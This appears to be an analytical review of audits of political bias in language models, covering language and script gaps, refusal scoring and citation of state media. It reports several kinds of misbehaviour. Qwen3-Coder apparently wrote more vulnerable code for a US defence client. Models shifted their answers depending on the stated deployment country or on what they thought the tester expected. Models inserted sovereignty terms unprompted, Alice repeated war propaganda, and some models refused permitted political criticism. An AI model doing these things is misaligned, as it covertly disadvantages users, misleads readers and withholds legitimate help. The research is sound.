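The best evidence on current models comes from the testing company Vals AI. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China in five languages or scripts. The main chart covers 25 models: ten Chinese, eleven American, and one each from South Korea, France, Canada and Germany. They include Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K3, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

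The audit measures "pro-China lean" on a scale from −1 to +1. An answer leans towards China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government in terms that a Western liberal democrat would consider positive, or favours government authority on a question of values. Mixed answers score 0. Readers of the chart can choose whether a refusal counts as 0, counts as +1 or drops out, and the choice can matter a great deal. Take an invented model that refuses 40 of 100 questions, gives 20 pro-China answers scored +1 and gives 40 critical answers scored −1:

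| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Count as 0 | (20 − 40) / 100 | −0.20 |
| Count as +1 | (20 + 40 − 40) / 100 | +0.20 |
| Leave out | (20 − 40) / 60 | −0.33 |

The same answers can make the model look either mildly critical of China or mildly favourable to it, depending on how refusals are scored. The favourable rating depends on the assumption that a refusal serves the government, which is reasonable for a question about Tiananmen but less so for one on which a model might decline to give any opinion.

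Current Chinese models lean towards Beijing more often by endorsing the official position than by refusing to answer. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did. The models were also less uniform than their reputation suggests. For example, when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Beijing company Z.ai, answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and human rights organisations.

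The groups also seem to overlap. If the main chart runs from most to least pro-China, as its order suggests, the South Korean model Solar Pro 4 leans further towards China than four of the ten Chinese models, and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro leans less towards it than the American Gemini 4 Argon. A model's country of origin therefore helps predict its answers, but not reliably.

The pro-China lean scale measures how closely a model's answers match Beijing's account, not how often that account is true. For example, a model that correctly credits the government with reducing poverty scores as more pro-China because it agrees with an official position.

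### Deployment country, answer format and agents

Ozerov found that most models, both American and Chinese, gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger in the Chinese models. One explanation is that a model uses the language of the prompt to infer where the user is and what kind of answer is appropriate there. To test this, Ozerov added a system prompt stating that the model was running inside a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia or Taiwan. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the stated country was mainland China than when it was the United States.

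The model's training did not change between these tests, so the stated country must have altered which of its learned responses it gave. Buyers who rely on an audit may therefore get different answers than the auditor did. For example, an assistant told that it works for a bank in Ohio may answer more critically about China than it did in the audit, and one told that it works at the bank's Shanghai branch may answer less critically.

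A model may do nonpolitical work differently depending on who the customer is. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-Coder wrote the same web application for different named clients. An automated attack succeeded against 70% of the versions for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Luria's company, Hirundo, sells modified models and chose this task from eleven because it showed the largest gaps. Wider testing is needed before anyone treats the result as a general property of Chinese models.

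Ozerov's results also changed, sometimes substantially, when the models had to answer yes or no instead of writing free text. In the yes-or-no format, the models reasoned much more often about what the tester expected, which makes those answers a poorer guide to how they treat ordinary users. The difference between simplified and traditional Chinese was small in free text but much larger in a multiple-choice version. Audits that force a choice may therefore produce different results from audits that allow free text, even for the same model, and free text is closer to normal use.

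Ozerov also ran Chinese models inside two agent harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. Refusals, endorsements of official positions and overall lean typically decreased. Ozerov does not establish why, but developers may do most of their political training on ordinary conversations, so that it has less effect when the model's instructions are mostly about editing files.

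Political content can appear even when nobody asks for it. In some routine tasks, models inserted official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI's most recent image model also did this. A user who asks for a list of shipping destinations is unlikely to check it for a position on sovereignty, so such wording may influence more people than an answer to a direct question about Taiwan.

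### Taiwan's sovereignty as a test

Taiwan governs itself, but China claims it as part of its territory. The author of a benchmark on the subject has an obvious stake in the answer. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, is a member of Taiwan's parliament, who put ten questions such as "Is Taiwan a country?" to 17 models in traditional Chinese and English. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, contain no evasions and avoid a list of phrases that Ko associates with Beijing. These are some of the scores out of ten:

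| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 9 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |

The gap between American and Chinese models is too wide to be an accident of scoring, but the exact scores are less reliable. Under a literal reading of the scoring rules, an answer fails if it contains the phrase "One China principle", even if it accurately reports this as Beijing's position and describes Taiwan's elected government. An answer that calls Taiwan's status disputed could also fail, though many diplomats would give that answer. Ko scored the answers, with a second reviewer only for ambiguous cases.

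Ko makes more of a second result, that three Chinese models did worse in English than in Chinese, and takes it to suggest that their developers deliberately direct Chinese government narratives at foreign readers. With ten questions, the evidence for this is thin. Ko compares the languages with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that a model passed in one language and failed in the other:

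χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

where b is the number passed only in Chinese and c the number passed only in English. A value above 3.84 is conventionally significant. For Qwen 2.5 and Kimi, whose scores differ by one, χ² can't exceed 1. For DeepSeek it can't exceed 4, and an exact version of the test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a probability of at least 12.5% that a difference this large would arise by chance. Ko also reports that 15 of the 17 models showed a language bias. But four of them, including Qwen3 Max with its two zeros, got the same result in both languages on every question, so the number can be no higher than 13.

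By contrast, most other evidence on Chinese models shows more refusals in Chinese (Pan and Xu) or more favourable answers in Chinese (Ozerov). Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* is an exception. It reports on a China Media Project test in which Qwen's English answers did more to redirect the reader than its Chinese ones, and used language like that of China's foreign ministry. One English answer said that negative opinion abroad often came from "misinformation, misunderstanding or deliberate smearing".

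These results may be compatible. A developer could expect readers in China to know the official position already and foreign readers to need persuading, much as state media write differently for the two audiences. Ko also used traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong, and Ozerov found answers in that script slightly less pro-China than answers in simplified Chinese. To settle this, someone would have to ask several hundred questions in both scripts and in English, and score refusals separately from persuasion.

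### Tests by the United States government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has tested Chinese models for what it calls Chinese Communist Party narratives. In September 2025, CAISI reported that three DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" narratives as four American models did. Readers can tell little from the ratio alone about how often this happened, since 4% versus 1% and 80% versus 20% are both fourfold differences.

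The announcement also reads partly as advocacy. The commerce secretary declares in it that "American AI dominates" and calls reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the agency to evaluate Chinese models, and the agency also works to advance American leadership in AI. This gives readers reason to look for the underlying scores, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong, and independent audits have found the same difference between DeepSeek and American models.

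In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, in four languages. It measured the model's "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that the model's answers agree with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model the agency had tested. It scored 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its question set since September, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

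An American company could test Kimi in English, find little to worry about, and then offer it to Chinese-speaking customers, who would get quite different answers. The agency has kept evaluating Chinese models in 2026, but not always on this subject. Its joint assessment with the British AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), concentrates on cyber capabilities.

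### Russian assistants

Russia has far fewer models to audit. Ihor Samokhodskyi, the founder of Policy Genome, ran the most detailed test of Yandex's assistant Alice. He put seven questions based on Russian war narratives to Alice and five other chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The others were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, according to Euronews (2026). Two evaluators scored the 126 answers.

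The Lithuanian website Res Publica reports that Alice endorsed the Kremlin's narrative in six of seven answers in Russian, including claims that the Bucha massacre was staged and that Nazis run Ukraine. In English, it refused to answer six of the seven questions. With so few questions, each answer changes the percentage by 14 points, but the difference between languages is too large to dismiss. It is also what one would expect from an assistant designed mainly for people in Russia.

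In *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, Samokhodskyi states that the method does not aim to prove intent or infer causes. Samokhodskyi goes further in an article for a Ukrainian newspaper, describing Alice as "delivering Kremlin propaganda to millions". The article also discloses that the European Union funded the research. All the questions came from Russian disinformation, so the audit could not show whether any of the six chatbots repeated false claims from the Ukrainian side.

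Like the Chinese models, Alice may have shifted from refusing questions to repeating the government's account. The Moscow Times reported that Alice was refusing questions about Bucha in May 2024, when the head of Russia's Presidential Human Rights Council complained about chatbots' silence on the war and noted that ChatGPT did answer. By January 2026, Alice was answering in Russian and repeating the government's account of Bucha. Nobody has shown that official complaints caused this, but they do show that a refusal can displease a government that wants its own account repeated.

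*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) analysed 156,486 answers to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures. The study tested 14 models or model versions in up to six languages. These included YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat, which belong to Russia's two leading model families. Only 3.3% of all answers were refusals, but the two Russian models refused very often in Russian, especially when asked about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen likewise refused more often when asked about Chinese figures than about others.

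The researchers also sorted refusals by form. An error message or an identical stock reply to many different questions suggests that a separate program blocked the answer, whereas refusals in varied wording more likely come from the model itself. GigaChat and YandexGPT gave many stock replies. For example, when asked about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that the internet has many sites on the subject and linked to Yandex's search page.

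Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out much of what other models mentioned, which a count of refusals would have missed. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when at least 80% of the models that gave a valid answer linked a person to something, such as a war crime or an advance in human rights, and another model did not. This makes agreement among a mostly Western set of models the standard for a complete answer. The evidence on China is also limited, because enough models agreed on a link to a crime for only 9 of 57 Chinese figures. Wenxiaoyan's answers were shorter than most, and shorter answers leave more out whatever the reason for their length.

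### American models on American subjects

Most of these audits test American models on subjects that are sensitive in other countries, which the models' developers have little reason to restrict. Noels and colleagues ran one of the few tests of how an American model handles American politics. With Google's default safety filters on, Gemini refused more often than any other Western model tested, and most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Many of these refusals were error messages, so the filters were probably responsible.

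Gemini, like the Russian and some of the Chinese models, was least willing to discuss politicians from its own country, though none of the American rules described earlier required this. Google may have wanted to avoid complaints about its treatment of American politicians. Refusals concentrated on domestic politics are therefore weak evidence of state pressure unless there is also other evidence, such as the legal duties and the less sensitive control questions that Pan and Xu had for China.

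Even so, refusals have different consequences in the two countries. An American can ask Claude or Grok if Gemini refuses to answer, and the other American models in the study showed no clear tendency to refuse questions about American figures. People in China mainly have access to services that must all meet the same standard.

American models may also avoid criticising foreign governments. The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) reports a study in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta often refused to criticise authoritarian leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticised leaders of democracies. This incident-database entry is AI-generated, and it is too weak to rely on until it is checked against the study's questions and refusal rates. Ozerov gives firmer evidence that the problem extends beyond Chinese developers, finding that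 some non-Chinese models occasionally repeat Chinese government narratives.

Russian scholars have raised the opposite concern. Baysha and Trofimov (2026), in *Об идеологических предвзятостях генеративного ИИ*, examine how ChatGPT portrays the war in Ukraine, on the grounds that a model can reproduce the ideological biases of its training texts, including Western media. The concern is legitimate and applies to any country's press. Testing it would require questions on which Western coverage was demonstrably wrong or incomplete, as well as questions on which Russian claims are false. A counterpart to Pan and Xu's study could draw its questions from material that American officials have tried to suppress, such as leaked documents, and include less sensitive questions about the same institutions.

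### Gulf, Indian and locally adapted models

The evidence is much poorer for models from other countries. Neither Ozerov's main comparison nor that of Noels and colleagues includes a model from the Gulf states or India. Ko cites a study by Peng and colleagues of 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East, which found that most leaned left or centre-left, and that neither a model's size nor its openness strongly predicted its political behaviour. A left–right score can't show whether the Emirati models Falcon and Jais would report criticism of the United Arab Emirates' rulers, or whether an Indian model would describe Kashmir as India's government does.

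It would be risky to fill this gap by assuming that a model shares the outlook of the country it serves. Kamińska and Klynina tested the common assumption that a model adapted for Ukrainian will resist Russian narratives and one adapted for Russian will reinforce them. When they asked the adapted versions of Gemma in Russian about ten such narratives, the Russian-oriented version rejected them most strongly and a Ukrainian-oriented version resisted them least. They attribute this to the composition and languages of the training text and to the format of the questions. The Russian-oriented model, Saiga, is open-weight and not part of a state-regulated company's service, so its answers can't be used to predict Alice's.

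## Audits of the same model in different languages

DeepSeek and GPT-4o differ in their developer, the law it works under, their training text and their post-training. Asking one model the same question in two languages changes much less, because the weights and the developer stay the same. Models draw more heavily on text in the language of the question, so differences between the two answers can reveal differences between the training text in each language.

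Auditing one model in several languages holds the developer constant, but post-training and filters can work differently in each language. Asked about the war in Ukraine, Yandex's assistant Alice repeated the Kremlin's account in Russian, refused to answer in English, and mostly avoided the questions in Ukrainian, according to Euronews. Differences in training text could explain why the answers differ, but are unlikely to explain why the assistant answers in one language and refuses in another. A model may also use the language of a question to guess where the user lives.

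### Chinese and English answers about China

Waight and colleagues showed that further training on scripted Chinese news changed a small model's answers most when the questions were in Chinese. If commercial models had learned from similar text, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In a preregistered test of this prediction, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions such as whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether China's legislature is a "rubber stamp", once in each language.

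Nine research assistants, all fluent in Chinese, then chose the more favourable answer in each pair. To hide which answer came from which language, the researchers translated one of the two so both were in Chinese or both in English. The assistants had no written definition of "favourable" and relied on their own knowledge of politics.

The result is a win rate. For each question, the researchers took the share of raters who chose the answer to the Chinese prompt, and then averaged these shares. Here is an invented example with four questions of each kind, showing how many of the nine raters chose that answer:

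| Questions | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About China | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 27/36 = 75% |
| About other countries | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 18/36 = 50% |

In the real test, the win rate was 75.3% for 70 questions about China and 52.8% for 191 questions about other countries and their leaders. As in the training experiment, the win rate measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so Chinese answers could win every time by being only slightly less critical.

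The 52.8% is an average of scores that fell into two groups, as in the second row of the example. On some questions most raters preferred the Chinese-prompted answer, and on others most preferred the English-prompted one. Language therefore affected answers about other countries too, but in both directions, which is why the average is near 50%.

The team repeated the test on four models with 828 questions about six countries, using an LLM judge instead of human raters. On questions about China, the answer to the Chinese prompt won 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model had the wider gap. The judge came from the same company as the model it was judging, which could have distorted the scores, but correcting them with a sample of human ratings changed little.

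Researchers' questions can be blunter than the ones people normally ask, so the team also used 822 real prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT's models. Another 130 prompts came from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

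In a sample of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, users asked the model to write something, such as a school essay or a document for work, in 46 and asked for information or a view in 29. A favourable slant in such texts could therefore reach readers who never used the chatbot.

The developer can still matter more than the prompt language. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o in the same language, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of the questions. Pan and Xu likewise found that refusals differed less between languages than between Chinese and American models. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) tested models in the six official UN languages and found that the prompt language and the developer's region together produced a wider ideological divide than either did alone.

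### Press freedom in 37 countries

A language gap in one country, China, could have causes unrelated to its press, so Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. In such a country, government press controls affect much of what anyone can read in that language. Arabic, English and Spanish are spread too widely to qualify, and Russia is not among the 37 either.

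The researchers asked the same four models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in both the national language and English. An LLM judge chose the answer that reflected better on the country, and it chose the national-language answer more often for countries with less press freedom. For the countries with the most press freedom, the Claude models' answers were about equally favourable in both languages, while the GPT models' answers were somewhat less favourable in the national language.

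Only ten of the 37 countries fall into the two lowest press-freedom bands, and the lowest band includes both Turkmenistan and India, which has a large private press. The team repeated the analysis with separate measures of online censorship, freedom of expression and state control of political messages in the media, and found the same pattern. The pattern was much weaker for questions about leaders, especially with Claude, which tends to avoid judging politicians.

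In an article for the political science site Good Authority, Waight and colleagues explain that peer review took almost a year and a half, and that the companies had essentially retired all four models by the time the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They reran the analyses with the latest ChatGPT and Claude models and added recent ones from DeepSeek and Grok. The pattern held for GPT-5.5, which they tested on 38 countries. The team says "the findings hold steady", and readers can explore the new results on the study's companion website.

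That makes it unlikely that the gap was a fault of one generation of models. But the same team repeated the study with the same basic design, so any flaw in the questions or the judging could have carried over. Vals AI's separate audit of October 2026 also found that most models favoured China more in simplified Chinese than in English. This supports the result for China but does not test the results for the other 37 countries.

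### One language in two scripts

Chinese and English differ in grammar and vocabulary as well as in who writes them, so any of these differences could explain why a model answers differently in each language. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) reduces this problem by comparing the simplified characters of mainland China with the traditional ones of Taiwan and Hong Kong. "Tell me about Taiwan" has the same words in the same order in both scripts, but many of the characters have different computer codes, so a model can tell the versions apart.

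The researchers gave seven American models prompts of this form, repeating each one ten times. The subjects included 582 keywords known to trigger censorship in China, 500 people from a database of political prisoners and, as a control, 491 random nouns. In one example, ChatGPT answered a prompt about the Uyghurs in simplified characters by describing their language, festivals and farming, and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. When prompted in traditional characters, it wrote about surveillance, concentration camps and genocide.

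To compare thousands of answers, the team trained a classifier, CensorshipDetector, to tell articles in Baidu Baike, the censored encyclopedia, from articles in the Chinese-language Wikipedia. They then tested it on newspaper articles, which were not in its training data. It labelled 2,803 of 3,007 state media articles (93%) as censored and 1,769 of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* (87%) as uncensored, for an overall accuracy of 91%.

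The 91% refers to telling these two groups of newspaper articles apart. The detector identifies whether a text resembles writing published under censorship, not what a censor deleted. Its success with newspapers shows that it learned more than the quirks of two encyclopedias, but it could still have learned mainland vocabulary and house style, which also differ from those of *The New York Times*.

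The study also measured how opinionated the answers were and how closely their wording linked each subject to positive or negative adjectives. Answers in simplified characters tended to be more neutral. However, some models also treated the two scripts differently when asked about random nouns, where censorship is an unlikely cause:

| Measure | Models with the predicted difference on sensitive subjects | Of these, models that also differed on random nouns |
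|---|---|---|
| Strength of opinion | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| CensorshipDetector | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 |
| Links to adjectives | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Both Claude models |

Six of the eleven positive results have no matching difference on the control nouns. The other five have one, which makes them weaker evidence of censorship, but they could still be correct because a model could have both a general difference between scripts and a larger one on sensitive subjects. The detector classed almost none of the Claude models' answers in simplified Chinese as censored but many of their answers in traditional Chinese, the reverse of the expected pattern.

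Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of censorship bias in every model, but they count a difference in refusals in either direction as evidence. Five of the seven models refused more often in traditional characters, the opposite of what we would expect from models that had absorbed mainland taboos. The evidence is therefore good for GPT-4o and the two Gemini models and much weaker for Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All seven models date from 2024. In the Vals AI audit, newer models' free-text answers differed little between the scripts.

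### Answers about the war in Ukraine

Russian and Ukrainian suit this kind of test because each side in the war has its own press and its own account of events. Comparing languages within one chatbot is also more informative than comparing them across several, because differences between chatbots could easily hide the effect of language. *Stochastic lies*, an audit of Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat on Russian disinformation about the war, found major differences in accuracy between the three.

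In the 112-language test, Chupilkin subtracted the models' average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from their average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, so the leans towards Ukraine of 70 points in Ukrainian and 45 in Russian are scores of −70 and −45. The average across countries, based on their official languages, was −48, and Mandarin scored −43. Russian was therefore close to the average, and most of the 25-point gap between Russian and Ukrainian comes from how strongly the models supported Ukraine in Ukrainian. State control of Russian media may still have weakened the lean towards Ukraine in Russian.

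Countries whose languages drew answers less favourable to Ukraine also tended to have more favourable public opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors). Chupilkin suspects wartime messaging, which could produce these correlations, but so could ordinary public opinion, if people in each country wrote what they thought.

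A model's poor grasp of a language could also look like a political lean. Suppose a model agrees 12% with the pro-Russian statements and 82% with the pro-Ukrainian ones, for a score of −70. In a language it barely understands, its ratings might move towards the middle, to 35% and 62%, for a score of −27, which would look much friendlier to Russia. The study's weakest lean towards Ukraine, −27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little text online. Poor comprehension is a much less likely reason for the gap between Swedish (−54) and Mandarin (−43), since there is plenty of training text in both.

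Kamińska and Klynina found that asking in Russian widened the differences between related models. Over ten prompts, support for the factual position from Lapa, a version of Gemma adapted for Ukrainian, was below the average of the four models they compared by a mean of 9.5 points in English, 12 in Ukrainian and 18.5 in Russian. When asked in Russian, the unadapted Gemma gave only 35% support to the position that Ukrainians and Russians are distinct nations. Gemma's lead over the four-model average in Russian rose from 1 point per prompt with expert-style questions to about 6 with conversational ones.

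Some language gaps in American chatbots probably come from uneven post-training or filtering. *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024) audited three chatbots in October 2023 and again in May 2024. After Google replaced Bard with Gemini, the share of its answers to English prompts that mentioned the Russian perspective fell from 43% to 33%. For Russian prompts, only Microsoft's Copilot changed, and for Ukrainian prompts, none of the three changed much. A company may therefore improve its English answers and leave the others as they were. Mentioning the Russian perspective isn't always a fault, however, since an answer has to mention a claim to rebut it. Ahmed and colleagues describe an audit by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot followed Russian information controls more closely when asked about Russia's government in Russian.

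### Translation and tone

Translating either the questions or the answers can create a false gap between languages. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked in Ukrainian and Russian which side is justified in the war, but used Google Translate for the Ukrainian version because of a technical problem. Any difference in the answers could be partly due to the translation tool. Chupilkin's translations had only automatic checks. The main advantage of the two-script comparison is that it avoids nearly all of this difficulty.

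Waight and colleagues had the LLM judge compare each pair of answers twice, once in English with the Chinese answer translated, and once in Chinese with the English answer translated. If translation made text sound blander or warmer, it would affect each side once, so averaging the two results should cancel much of the distortion. In the 37-country study, the GPT results were nearly the same in either language, but the pattern for Claude was somewhat weaker when the judge read both answers in the national language.

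Answers to Chinese prompts were more favorable in 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons on Russia and North Korea, depending on the model, but showed no clear tendency to be more favorable on the United States and Britain. Friendlier coverage of China's partners in the Chinese press could explain this difference. General politeness about governments in Chinese writing would not, because it should also make answers about the United States and Britain more favorable.

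A win rate also can't show whether the Chinese answers are unusually kind to Beijing or the English ones unusually harsh, and the audit of China used only English for comparison. In the 37-country study, the team replaced English as the comparison language with Spanish and then with Chinese for 30% of the questions. The pattern held in every case except Claude Sonnet with Chinese. Western hostility in English text is therefore unlikely to explain the link with press freedom, though it may account for part of the 75.3%.

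### Culture and public opinion

People who share a language often share opinions, and those opinions would enter the training text even without government interference. The random nouns in the two-script study control for general differences in how people in the mainland, Taiwan and Hong Kong write, but not for a real difference of opinion about Taiwan's status, which would appear only in answers on sensitive subjects, just as the effect of censorship would.

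As a different control, Waight and colleagues asked about the United States and China in the languages of the 37 countries. They mostly did not find the pattern they had found for questions about the speakers' own country, so speakers of these languages don't seem to write more favourably about governments in general. However, answers about China were somewhat more favourable in the languages of countries with less press freedom. That could reflect friendly coverage of China in those countries' controlled media, or their citizens' own views.

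None of these comparisons can fully separate the effects of state control from those of opinion, partly because state media help form opinion. The training experiment comes closest because it compared scripted news with unscripted articles from the same press, but it cannot show how much of the gap in GPT-4o or Claude comes from scripting.

The team's test on childhood vaccines shows that official text can affect a model's answers even when it carries no political message. They asked three models, in the main language of each of 59 countries, at what age children should receive a particular dose. The models gave the American schedule most often. But where the national schedule differed from the American one, they were more likely to give the national answer if most speakers of the language lived in that country. Health ministries produce most of the text about their own schedules, much as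 a government with a controlled press produces most of the text about itself.

### Guesses about the user

A model might have learned both accounts of a disputed event and give the one it associates with the user's country. Balancing the training text would not necessarily prevent this, so the remedy would be different. In Vals AI's experiment, some models became more favourable to China when told that they were running there, which shows that a location can have this effect. The experiment does not show that models infer a location from language alone.

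The vaccine results suggest that the models tested made little use of such guesses about the user's country. Someone who asks in Icelandic about a child's vaccinations probably wants Iceland's schedule. But for doses where the national schedule differed from the American one, the three models gave the American answer 50.8% to 68.8% of the time. This is only modest evidence against the explanation, because the models may have guessed the country correctly without knowing its schedule.

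Ahmed and colleagues wrote prompts in English and told the models to answer in simplified or traditional characters, to separate the effect of the question's language from that of the answer's. This reduced the differences for most models but did not remove them, so the language of the answer itself has some influence. But a request for simplified characters may also suggest a reader in mainland China.

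A model can also apply a country's speech restrictions to users who live elsewhere. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, tested ten models from Australia. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism concerning five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14% for five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, it usually cited laws against insulting the monarch in its reasoning. The testers' location did not change, so the subject of the request must have caused the difference in refusals. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, so training on the web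 does not make this behaviour unavoidable.

The language of a question can interact with other cues in the prompt. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave five models political questionnaires in three languages. It found that the differences between languages changed when the prompt assigned the model a political identity. The paper warns against treating its estimates as the effect of language alone.

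Researchers could separate the effects of language and location by varying both. They would ask the same questions in Chinese and English, and in each language tell the model that the user lives in Shanghai or in Toronto. If the Chinese answers became as critical as the English ones when the model was told the user lived in Toronto, the model's guesses about location would explain the gap. If they stayed more favourable to Beijing, the cause would more likely be the Chinese training text or post-training that differs by language. If the developer of an open-weight model had published its training data, researchers could also remove the scripted news, retrain the model and see whether the gap narrowed.

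## Audits of the news sources that AI assistants cite

Many assistants now search the web before they answer and list the pages they used. These citations are an imperfect measure of which sources an assistant trusts, but users can see them, and auditors can count them even when the model's weights and training data are secret.

### How an assistant comes to cite a page

When someone asks about recent news, the model usually writes one or more search queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages from its index. The model opens some of these pages, writes an answer, and attaches links to some of its sentences. The answer and its links therefore depend on which pages the search engine returns and in what order, as well as on how the model words its queries, which pages it reads, how far it relies on them and which it shows the user.

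Suppose a search returns ten pages, six of them from state-controlled outlets, and the answer cites four of the ten, two of them from those outlets. State-controlled outlets supplied 60% of the results but received 50% of the citations, so the model chose them slightly less often than a random draw would have on average. An auditor who sees only the answer can't tell whether the model favored these outlets or the search returned many of their pages.

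The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examines both which pages AI assistants read and which they use in their answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 read more pages per answer than Mistral Large, including more from Russian state-aligned and sanctioned sites, but drew its answers from fewer state-linked sites. Claude searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so counting links would have missed some of its sources. The researchers therefore had to read the answers to find out which sources Claude had used.

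### Questions in English and in national languages

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) makes the broadest comparison across countries. It combines ownership records for 9,761 news sites with estimates of web traffic, and uses State Media Monitor's ratings to identify 298 of the sites as state-controlled. It then tests whether assistants cite these outlets more often than their share of national news traffic would predict.

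Their first set of citations came from Ahrefs, a company that sells web-marketing data. The set covers ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Google's AI Overviews, and the questions are mostly in English. In the median country, state-controlled outlets received between 0.50 and 0.99 times the citations that their traffic predicted, depending on the assistant. The shortfall was statistically significant only for Copilot, which had the lowest ratio, 0.50. These data therefore show no general preference for state-controlled outlets.

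The assistants did share some preferences. Their rankings of a country's outlets had a median correlation of 0.65 with each other, but only 0.51 with the ranking by traffic. If traffic were the only thing the assistants had in common, the expected correlation between them would be about 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26. Similar search results or similar training text could explain the extra agreement. Either way, a user who checks one assistant against another gets a less independent second opinion than it seems.

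The second set of citations came from Search Arena, a collection of real users' questions to assistants with search. About 40% of the questions were not in English. The researchers counted only citations of outlets from the user's own country, and only when the user had asked in that country's national language. This left 2,961 citations in 16 countries.

For each group of outlets, they divided the observed number of citations by the number that its traffic predicted. Chinese state-controlled outlets, for example, had 16.8% of Chinese news traffic, which predicts about 116 of the 689 citations of Chinese outlets. They received 158, or almost 1.4 times as many. Assistants tend to cite large outlets less than their traffic would suggest, so the researchers also calculated the ratio for commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. These are the results for some of the countries:

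| Country | Citations of its outlets | Of these, state-controlled | State-controlled, relative to traffic | Matched commercial, relative to traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,037 | 233 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| China | 689 | 158 | 1.37 | 0.59 |
| Vietnam | 625 | 16 | 3.46 | 0.57 |
| Brazil | 258 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Czechia | 55 | 11 | 5.69 | 0.17 |
| Hungary | 55 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.51 |
| Ukraine | 45 | 1 | 87.43 | 0.00 |
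| All 16 countries | 2,961 | | 1.01 | 0.61 |

The study's main result on state media is that assistants cited state-controlled outlets about 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic (1.01 divided by 0.61). If a state broadcaster and a commercial group each had 10% of a country's news traffic, the broadcaster would get 10.1% of the citations and the commercial group 6.1%. The gap arose because assistants cited commercial outlets less than their traffic predicted, while they cited state-controlled outlets almost exactly as much as predicted. Carragher and Carley had hypothesised that assistants cite state media more than traffic predicts, and a ratio of 1.01 does not support that.

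The difference between languages is clearer. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations when users asked in the country's own language and 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of this difference. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English did, and questions in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state-controlled outlets.

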